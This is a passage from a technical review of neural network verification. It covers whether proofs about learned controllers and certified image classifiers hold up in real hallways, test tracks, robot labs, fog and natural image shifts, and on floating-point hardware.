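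The published running times add up to between 42 and 115 processor-hours for each verified controller. About a tenth of that time was spent on the neural network and the rest on the models of the car and the scanner. Verifying a controller that used 41 scanner rays took too long, with two of the 100 pieces of the verification unfinished after 24 hours.

### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The team tested each controller in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one, with ten seven-second runs in each of two conditions. In the first condition they covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the second they left the hallway as it was. A ray that strikes a shiny surface can bounce away, and the scanner then reports that nothing is there. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the proof, where the car had to stay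 at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

The paper lists the runs by controller but does not give the totals below. They come from combining its table of proofs with its table of drives. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms, and TD3 is newer and more stable.

| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces (all TD3) | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
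| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces (both DDPG) | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **All proved** | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not proved, DDPG | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Not proved, TD3 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **All not proved** | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the covered hallway, controllers with a proof were safe in 91 percent of runs, and controllers without one were safe in 90 percent. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from these runs that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" when the surroundings resemble the model, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion. With so few runs, the true difference could be about ten points in either direction.

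The verifier ran out of time or crashed on each of the five unproved controllers without finding a counterexample, so they may well satisfy the specification too. There was therefore little reason to expect a contrast between them and the proved controllers.

The proved controllers hit a wall in six of their 70 runs in the covered hallway, and the team blames scanner faults that it could not eliminate. They would not have crashed if the model had been right in every run. In terms of the union bound given earlier, a wrong model led to a crash in about 9 percent of runs, even after the team had altered the hallway to suit the model.

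In the uncovered hallway, the proved controllers did no better than unproved ones trained with the same algorithm. Among TD3 controllers, both groups were safe in 90 percent of runs. Among DDPG controllers, the two with proofs were safe in 10 percent of runs and the four without in 50 percent. The proved group had a higher overall share of safe runs, 67 percent against 58, only because five of its seven controllers were trained with TD3, compared with one of the five unproved controllers.

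The size of the pieces might predict safety on the real car better than the proof does. A network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input makes the verifier's sets grow faster, so it needs smaller pieces. Ivanov and colleagues point out that such a network may also be less robust on the real car. The controllers that passed with half-centimetre pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed smaller pieces were safe in 2 of 20.

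That is a large difference, but the training algorithm explains it equally well. The only controller that could distinguish the two explanations is the TD3 controller on which the tool crashed, and it was safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs, the same as the other TD3 controllers. It is still possible that TD3 produces smoother networks, and that smoothness makes a controller both easier to verify and safer on the car. Testing this would require training many controllers with one algorithm and checking whether those that are easier to verify also drive more safely.

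### Adding reflections to the model

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation. They deleted five random rays near the corner, imitating a scan that had led to a real crash, and reran four of the controllers.

| Controller | Proof | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, first | 0.2 cm pieces | 24% | 0 of 10 |
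| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, second | none | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, first | 0.5 cm pieces | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, first | 0.5 cm pieces | 83% | 9 of 10 |

This simple stress test ranks the controllers in nearly the same order as the real hallway did. Anyone relying only on the proofs would have preferred the first controller, the worst of the four, to the second. But the team designed the test after seeing the crashes. Someone who had never looked at a faulty scan might not have thought to delete rays, just as nobody did when writing the environment model.

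In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used the recorded scans to account for reflections in the proof. Their scanner model calculates a clean scan from the hallway's geometry, then adds faults learned from the real data.

They trained a classifier to predict which rays go missing in which places, and set those rays to the maximum range. A network trained to output the faulty scans directly would be a continuous function, so in going from "wall at two metres" to "nothing within five metres" it would also output every distance in between. The real scanner doesn't do that, so the verifier would have to check readings that never occur.

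They judged this model by whether a controller steers the same way on modelled scans as on real ones, since an error in a single ray may not affect the driving. They then added a denoiser, which turns faulty scans back into clean ones, and proved that the car with it navigates safely despite the modelled faults.

This improves on the 2019 proof, but it holds only for the faults that the classifier predicts in one hallway. A building with different shiny surfaces needs its own recordings and denoiser. The classifier also makes mistakes, and the proof does not yet include a bound on its error, which Waite and colleagues leave to future work.

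### From a simulator to a test track

Simulated tests have the same weakness as proofs, because a simulator is also a model of the environment. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how well such tests carry over to a full-sized car. They used formal methods to specify the scenario and the safety rule exactly, so that they could run the same test in a simulator and on a track, but they did not prove anything about the car.

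In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and walks on. The cases vary in when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centres of the car and the pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 metres apart. The team ran 1,294 randomly chosen cases in a detailed simulation of a test site in California, with Apollo, an open-source driving system, controlling the car. About 2 percent of the cases broke the distance rule.

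They chose seven simulated cases to repeat on the track: two failures (F), three passes close to a failure in the three numbers (M), and two passes far from any failure (S). A Lincoln sedan running Apollo then drove these cases in 23 runs, with a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian.

| Case | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approaches on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
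| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 were safe. If the simulator's results were unrelated to what happened on the track, a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.9 percent, treating the runs as independent. So the simulator was informative, but 23 runs are too few to measure precisely how informative. The share of simulated failures that would be unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25 to 91 percent, given five out of eight.

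The simulated distances were poor predictors of which passes would be repeated on the track. M3 had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven cases, but on the track the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. M3's position next to known failures was a better warning of this than its simulated distance.

Some of the mismatch comes from the equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone had to press a button when a timer ran out. To remove that source of error, the team simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly account for a slight uphill slope. The five simulations of each run also differed from each other, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator doesn't behave identically every time.

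Fremont and colleagues measured the differences between simulated and real paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest gap between two paths after allowing for small shifts in time. If the real car always stays within one metre of its simulated path, then exceeding the clearance limit by more than a metre in simulation guarantees that the real car also meets the limit. The measured gaps were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. The simulations could not guarantee real clearance in any of the seven cases, because none had exceeded the limit by more than 3.45 metres in simulation.

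The team also replayed Apollo's logs of the six unsafe runs. In four of them, Apollo kept switching between letting the pedestrian pass and going first. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A proof about the planner alone would not have covered this detection failure.

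Zhao and colleagues consider how many real tests it takes to trust a simulator. Their invented example has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). They want 95 percent confidence that the two estimated rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these numbers give only 83 percent. More simulated runs reduce the random error but not the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can remove.

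They add that the failures themselves can differ even when the failure rates are equal. A simulated failure that never happens on the road wastes some engineering time, while a hazard the simulator misses can kill someone. M3 is the most worrying case in the track study by that standard, even though it is only one run in 15.

### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

A vehicle can also check while it is running whether the proof still applies. This requires knowing what the proof assumes, which can be difficult. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety. Assumptions about the system model were the most common. Papers rarely stated assumptions about the neural networks, and often left those about sensors and perception vague. The racing car crashed because of this kind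 of assumption about its sensor.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn the assumptions into a running estimate of safety in three steps:

1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, for example that it starts in a certain region and moves as the model says.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates from the latest observations how likely the assumption is to hold. Then calibrate it, so that the estimates match how often the assumption really holds.
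3. Combine the estimates into one. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest way is to multiply.

Let A mean that all the assumptions hold. The proof guarantees safety whenever A is true, so

Pr(safe) = Pr(A) + (1 − Pr(A)) · Pr(safe | A fails)

A calibrated estimate of Pr(A) is therefore never too optimistic about safety, and it is close if the system is rarely safe once an assumption fails. Ruchkin and colleagues measured how often that happ ​ened in two systems with neural controllers. In Mountain Car, the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof allowed, and the car still succeeded in 18 percent of the cases where an assumption failed. The other system was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its fin sometimes got stuck, and it stayed safe in 6 percent of the cases where an assumption failed. If the car's monitors put Pr(A) at 70 percent, for example, its chance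 of success would be about 75 percent.

These figures are low partly because the chosen disturbances, a steeper hill and a stuck fin, are serious problems. Many failed assumptions are harmless, and a monitor that raised an alarm for every one would be a nuisance.

The next table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen safe case higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

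| Monitor | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or current state only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Match with the model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination, fitted to joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helps, but a score of around 0.8 still means many missed failures or false alarms. The product of the monitors' confidences was also overconfident by up to 18 percentage points in both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to reduce this by penalising overconfidence during calibration, which worked for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the result for Mountain Car. They suggest using the monitors for early warning rather than for final decisions about safety. Both systems were simulated, so the monitors have not been tested on unexpected conditions other than those their designers built in.

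A stricter approach is to block any action that the proof doesn't cover. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives arithmetic conditions from a proof about a model of a car. A program can use these conditions to check each action that a neural network proposes. The proof holds for any choice of the model's parameters. Even so, before anyone had put the controller in a real car, the model already differed significantly from the driving simulator in which the controller had to work.

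*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that large AI models could translate verification results and counterexamples into candidate rules for monitors. This might make monitors easier to write, but a rule derived from the proof's assumptions can't cover a hazard that those assumptions left out.

### Trials from 2026

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial, reported in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained a policy to steer a wheeled robot among obstacles, using a method that penalises the worst runs rather than the average one. They then ran the policy 500 times on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation.

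The verification step checks one state at a time. A verifier computes bounds on every action the policy could choose if its observations were slightly off. A program then simulates nine actions from within those bounds, each until the robot's next decision, and marks the state as safe if none leads to a collision. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass. The paper states clearly that this does not prove closed-loop safety.

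| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all states | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, states in runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The steady safety rate seems not to reflect a nearly fivefold increase in collisions, though He and colleagues take it as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world. Part of that increase may be chance, since the simulated collision rate varied by about five points between training runs. Even in runs that ended in a crash, more than nine in ten states passed the check. One bad decision can ruin a run, so an average over states is weak evidence about whole runs. The team attributes the drop in success to sensor noise and delays in the robot's response. The check as described allows for small observation errors but not for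 delays.

The safety rate was more useful for comparing policies within the simulator. Among the paper's seven training methods, those with higher safety rates mostly had fewer collisions. The clearest exception had the second-highest safety rate but collided in 15 percent of its runs.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo replace the proof with sampling. They start with a small region of states in which a Lyapunov function proves a simple linear controller safe, at least for a linear approximation of the physics. They train a neural policy on that region, test it on random simulated runs, and add any failures to the training set. Once the policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

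A policy passes if testing shows with 99 percent confidence that it breaks a rule or falls short of a stated level of performance in at most 1 percent of runs. If the number of tests is fixed, this requires 459 runs in a row without a failure, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The confidence level applies to a single round of testing, so repeated rounds make it more likely that a weak policy will pass. If 50 policies that each fail slightly more than 1 percent of the time were each tested once, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 40 percent.

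The final region was 6.14 times as large as the first for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, as the method's objective implies, both regions grew by about 57 percent along the average axis, since the cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve.

The team then tested three controllers on a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it: the linear controller, the neural policy, and a version of the neural policy trained with added noise. The linear controller was the one with a mathematical proof, but it failed in the wind because that proof rested on the crudest model. Both neural policies completed the course, and the version trained with noise followed it most accurately. Both had passed the statistical test without a violation, so the test result could not have been used to predict which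 would fly better.

Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning failed the statistical test, with violations in 3 to 20 percent of runs on the cart and 5 to 54 percent on the quadrotor. The team did not try them on hardware, which was sensible with a real quadrotor, but we therefore don't know how much worse they would have done. The study lacks the comparison that the racing-car study made possible.

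One comparison involves only policies that had passed a test. Those from the first stage of training had passed it on the small region, but on the cart, the one trained without noise failed to balance the pole. On the quadrotor, neither first-stage policy completed the course in a more realistic simulator. The final-stage policies succeeded in both cases.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for use. This resembles the idea that easily verified racing controllers are safer, and it has a similar problem. The final policies had a larger verified region, but they had also been trained much more on difficult starting states, which would probably have helped them with or without verification.

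## Certified image classifiers under natural changes in the images

The proofs did not account for the fan or the shiny walls in those trials. For a system that relies on a camera, the equivalent changes are fog, blur, a new lens or a new town. Certified robustness usually covers only tiny pixel changes, but the hope is that a certified classifier will also cope better with natural ones.

### What the usual certificate covers

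Let F(x)[i] be the score that a network gives class i for an image x, and let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the network's answer for x is i, the usual certificate is a proof that

F(x′)[i] > F(x′)[j] for every other class j and every image x′ within distance ε of x

The images within this radius ε form a "ball" around x. Verifiers mostly use the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Another common choice is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

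Such certificates apply to a new image only if it falls inside a certified ball. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that even the two most similar images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were more than 0.05 apart in L∞ distance. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, so certificates of that radius around every training image would not have covered any test image.

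Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 along with the training image closest to it. The network misreads that training image as an 8 after a change of at most 0.2 per pixel, and the test image is further away than that. No valid certificate around the training image could reach the test image, even with a better verifier. Part of the problem is how distance is measured. If a digit moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels at its edge go from black to nearly white, so the L∞ distance is close to 1 although a person would hardly notice the difference.

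The L2 distance has the same problem with photographs. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Brightening all of them by 0.1 moves the photo a distance of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) reports an average certified radius of 0.6 for a standard certification method on photos of this size. A change of 0.6 spread evenly over the photo alters each number by less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

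Geng and colleagues propose defining the set by which of the network's neurons are active, instead of by distance. For each digit, they list the ReLUs that are active on at least 99 percent of its training images and those inactive on at least 99 percent. A verifier proved that the network classifies as a 1 every possible image that matches the list for that digit. The list matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 percent. Across all ten digits, the lists matched 78 percent of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for shorter lists, which cover more images.

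This coverage is far better, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so it isn't evidence about blurred or badly lit digits. The list also describes what the network treats as a 1, which may differ from what is a 1. In 24 cases, a test image matched the list for a digit other than its label. The lists might be more useful during operation, to flag images that match none of them.

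### When the ball contains other digits

Training a network specially for robustness allows much larger radii, but at some point the ball starts to include images whose correct answer is different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a network with a proof that it classifies 87 percent of MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Such a change can lift a black background to 0.4 and dim a white stroke to 0.6, which leaves little contrast. (At a radius of 0.5, every image could turn into the same plain grey, so no network could have correct certificates for two different digits.)

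For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to change the original by up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under similar limits. Forty people then labelled the results. With the 0.4 limit, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

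The network kept the original label on 96 percent of the automatic images, much as the proof suggested it would. But it agreed with the people on only 63 percent of those images and 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but the specification was flawed because it required the same label throughout the ball, even where the correct label changed.

An ordinary network gave the same label as the people on 51 percent of the automatically generated images whose digit had really changed. Five networks designed for robustness did so on 8 to 27 percent, though the changes were larger than some of these networks were designed to withstand.

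Natural changes rarely turn a 3 into a 5, so these images can't be used to predict how a classifier will behave in fog. The explanation for them is more relevant to new conditions. A network can have a large certified radius because it relies on a feature that is hard to disturb but only happens to go with the right answer in one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half, which is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 in MNIST and is robust to changes of 0.4. The classifier described earlier that learned colour instead of shape could have had excellent certificates for the same reason.

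Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no choice of radius solves the problem in general. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image x₂ with a different correct label. Suppose another image x₁ has the same correct label as x but is further from x than x₂ is.

- With a radius below ε*, the certificate leaves out x₁, and the network may get x₁ wrong.
- With a radius of ε* or more, the certificate includes x₂, and the network is certain to get x₂ wrong.

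Avoiding this requires a distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone with such a distance could label a new image by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A network with a small certified radius may still classify x₁ correctly, but its certificate can't guarantee this.

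L2 distance can be a very poor measure of how much a photo's content has changed. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the photo an L2 distance of 19, about half as far as brightening the whole photo by a tenth. Current certified radii for photos are around 0.6, far too small to include either change, so the certificates' practical problem is that they cover too little.

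### Pixel robustness and natural shifts

Training for pixel robustness might still help a network handle natural changes, even outside the certified balls. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes, under 213 test conditions. They measured pixel robustness with attacks, not certificates. Many of the networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses a search to alter each training image so that the network fails, then trains the network on the altered images.

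Because accuracy on shifted photos tends to follow accuracy on the original ones, Taori and colleagues subtract this effect and define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the original test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ typically reach on the shifted set. A network with ρ = 0 has gained nothing beyond being a better classifier.

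On ImageNetV2, a new set of photos collected to reproduce the original test set, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks and 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Robustness to pixel attacks therefore did not help predict which networks would cope with the new photos.

Adversarial training helped with some other shifts. On two collections of video frames, where the score depends on a network's worst answer among neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points above the trend. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this is the natural shift most like a small pixel change. However, these networks had lost so much ordinary accuracy that, among those with the common ResNet-50 design, they scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below their ordinarily trained counterparts on the same frames.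 The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above the trend there and 5.7 points above its ordinarily trained counterpart.

Training on much more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it was unreliable. At best, it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

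*Generalist++* (2025) reports results for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photos with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. Five earlier training methods reached between 72.6 and 77.4 percent accuracy at the strongest level of corruption. The table compares adversarial training methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves accuracy over ordinary training.

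A benchmark from the 2023 verification competition is a small example of the reverse case, in which networks fail verification against pixel changes but perform moderately well under a natural shift. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to recognise German traffic signs. The networks' developers also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, keeping only the classes that exist in Germany too. One network's accuracy fell from 96 percent on German signs to 88 percent on Belgian signs and 82 percent on Chinese signs. The other's fell from 95 percent to 88 and 84 percent.

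The benchmark for these two networks and a third covered nine images at five radii each. As in 2026, no tool proved any of the 45 specifications, and the best tool found counterexamples to 42. Since only three were left open, at least six of the nine images failed at the smallest radius. A network could therefore fail certification and still classify more than four out of five foreign signs correctly. Nobody has trained a certifiable network on the same signs, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

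### Certified radii in fog

Sun and colleagues measured what happens to the certificates themselves when the images change. They studied randomised smoothing, the main method for certifying large networks. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

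(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.64. In practice the probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty.

The table gives the average certified radius for networks trained with added noise. A wrong answer counts as a radius of zero, so the average falls when the network makes more mistakes or when its correct answers become less stable. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

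| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, compression | 0.435 | 0.208 | 0.385 |
| Blur and distortion | 0.353 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.131 | 0.155 |

On ImageNet, the average certified radius fell by 57 percent over all the corruptions and by 74 percent for the group that includes fog. The likely reason is that the noise used in training varies from pixel to pixel, so the network learns to ignore fine grain, while fog changes large areas smoothly. Sun and colleagues confirmed this pattern by adding artificial waves of different widths to the images, and found that broad waves shrank the radii much more than fine ones.

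They then trained networks on images with changes at every scale and penalized inconsistent answers. On ImageNet, this raised the average radius under corruption from 0.256 to 0.399. Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty, because training with a simpler version of the penalty and without the new images reached 0.395. Fog and similar changes remained difficult, with an average radius of 0.242 compared with 0.751 on unaltered photos.

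Sun and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are not ready for use in the real world. Their results do show that the radii on clear photos poorly predict the radii in fog. But a certificate around a foggy photo is as valid as any other, and the study does not compare the accuracy of certified and ordinary classifiers in fog. It therefore does not establish whether certified classifiers perform worse in fog than ordinary ones or only lose certified robustness that ordinary ones never had.

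### Putting the natural change into the specification

A more direct approach is to prove something about fog or blur itself. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomised smoothing to transformations such as blur, and its classifiers also did better than two earlier methods on most of the corruptions in its tests. For changes that are hard to write down as a formula, such as snow, a second network can learn the change from examples. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, do this in three steps:

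1. Train a generator G on pairs of clean and altered images. It takes a clean image x and a short list of settings, and produces an altered version of x.
2. Feed the generator's output into the classifier, so that the two form one network.
3. Ask the verifier whether any z of size at most δ makes the classifier give a wrong answer on the image G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)).

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the settings the generator has learned for the image x, so δ is measured in standard deviations. If no such z exists, the classifier correctly classifies every image the generator can produce within that range.

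Image generators usually end by applying a smooth S-shaped function to each pixel, and verifiers for ReLU networks can't represent that function exactly. Wu and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines. If the verifier returns a counterexample that is impossible on the true curve, they add a tighter bound at that point and try again. For one pair of networks and sheared (slanted) digits, this raised the average largest provable δ from 0.139 to 0.157.

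They then applied the method to 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number of proofs.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits: size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small photos: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
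| Small photos: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The verifier found counterexamples for some of the remaining images and ran out of time on others, so the table doesn't show how often the classifier fails. Still, a proof at one strength is a poor guide to the next, since doubling δ for shear leaves only 4 of the 76 proofs. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) similarly reports that, in tests, a network's advantage at one degree of shift can vanish at a slightly higher degree.

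Even δ = 0.5 covers only part of what the generator has learned. Generators of this type treat each setting as a normally distributed variable. If a single setting controlled the whole change, δ = 0.1 would cover 8 percent of that setting's distribution, and δ = 0.5 would cover 38 percent. The shear network in the Dist Shift competition benchmark, which uses this method, has 792 inputs. Of these, 784 are the pixels of the clean image, so the other eight are presumably settings. All eight fall within 0.1 standard deviations of their averages in only about two cases in a billion. That figure probably understates the coverage, because some of the settings may hardly affect the image, but a proof about "shear" clearly covers much less than a reader would expect from the word.

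Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. An ordinary network classified 71.6 percent correctly, one trained against pixel attacks 79.5 percent, and one trained for shear 96.5 percent. Training against pixel attacks thus helped a little with this shift, but far less than training for the shift itself.

A fourth network, trained to rely on patterns that hold across different conditions, was 78.7 percent accurate on sheared digits, almost the same as the network trained against attacks. But at δ = 0.1 the verifier could prove only 37 percent of its answers, compared with 73.8 percent for the network trained against attacks. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to use verification alongside testing. Part of the gap, though, may be because one network was harder for the verifier to analyse.

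### The generator as the weak point

Verifiers now handle this type of query well, at least for small networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 Dist Shift instances in both 2023 and 2026. It remains uncertain whether the generator's images match the real ones.

A generator can fail to produce some images that occur in reality, and the proof doesn't cover those. It can also produce images that no camera would take, and a counterexample found among them may be meaningless. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, under favourable conditions, such a generator comes within a small distance of most real altered images, but they add that those conditions may not hold in practice. Even if they do, the proof covers the generated image and not the real one close to it. A proof that also covered small pixel changes around each generated image (a pixel ball) could close that gap, but the query doesn't include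 them.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples. They also note that collecting examples of a new shift can be expensive. The need for examples limits the method as evidence about unseen conditions, because anyone with enough foggy photos to train a generator can also test the classifier on them or add them to its training data. The proof also covers cases between the examples, but not a type of weather that nobody has photographed.

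In another benchmark from the 2023 competition, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The best tool proved 8 instances and found counterexamples to 13. In each counterexample, the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place, or the second network may have estimated the wrong distance from a correct picture, and the verification result doesn't show which error occurred.

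A generator can also supply the camera images for a closed-loop proof. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers had already used generators to verify neural controllers. The best-known case is TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway using camera images. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues trained a generator to produce the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers for everything else that varies. They joined the generator to the controller to form one network with only a handful of inputs instead of all the pixels. They could then prove that, for every image the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre line.

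Katz and colleagues also measured the generator's recall, which is roughly the share of reference images that have a close match among the generated ones. The reference images came from a flight simulator, so recall measures how well the generator copies the simulator, not how well either of them matches a real runway in the rain.

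## Proofs that fail for the network as deployed

The TaxiNet proof can mislead if the generator draws the wrong images. A proof can also fail on inputs it covers exactly. The processor may round numbers that the verifier treated as exact, the verifier may have a bug, or the engineers may have verified a simplified copy of the policy. The union bound given earlier combined these errors into one term, the chance of an invalid proof, with an invented value of 0.1 percent.

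### Rounding and the order of additions

A calculator that keeps three significant digits and works from left to right gives 0 for 1,000 + 4 − 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 before subtracting. It gives 4 for 1,000 − 1,000 + 4. Computers keep more digits but also round, so the order of operations can change their results too. Single precision, a standard number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and double precision keeps 53.

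A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. On a graphics processor, which does many additions in parallel, the order can change from run to run, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that the resulting guarantees can be wrong for the network as deployed. Jia and Rinard used several standard implementations of the same image classifiers and found images that the running network classified differently, even though they were in a set where the classification had supposedly been proved constant. The implementations also produced slightly different outputs after a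 single layer.

A verifier that computed exactly would not solve this, because the deployed network would still round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce on its actual hardware and software. None of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound. However, they had deliberately designed the test networks to behave differently in different computing environments, and Jia and Rinard had searched for failures. Both papers show what an attacker could do, but they are poor evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof when nobody is trying to make it fail.

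Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions to be sound in practice. If the deployed network always performs the same operations in the same order and precision, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound in practice. If the order can vary, the verifier has to account for the worst-case order, which they suspect is NP-hard to find.

For an ordinary network, a rough limit that holds for every order may be enough. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, and each result is off by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. Apart from tiny corrections, no intermediate result is larger than S, the sum of the numbers' absolute values. So in any order,

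rounding error ≤ (n − 1) · u · S, approximately.

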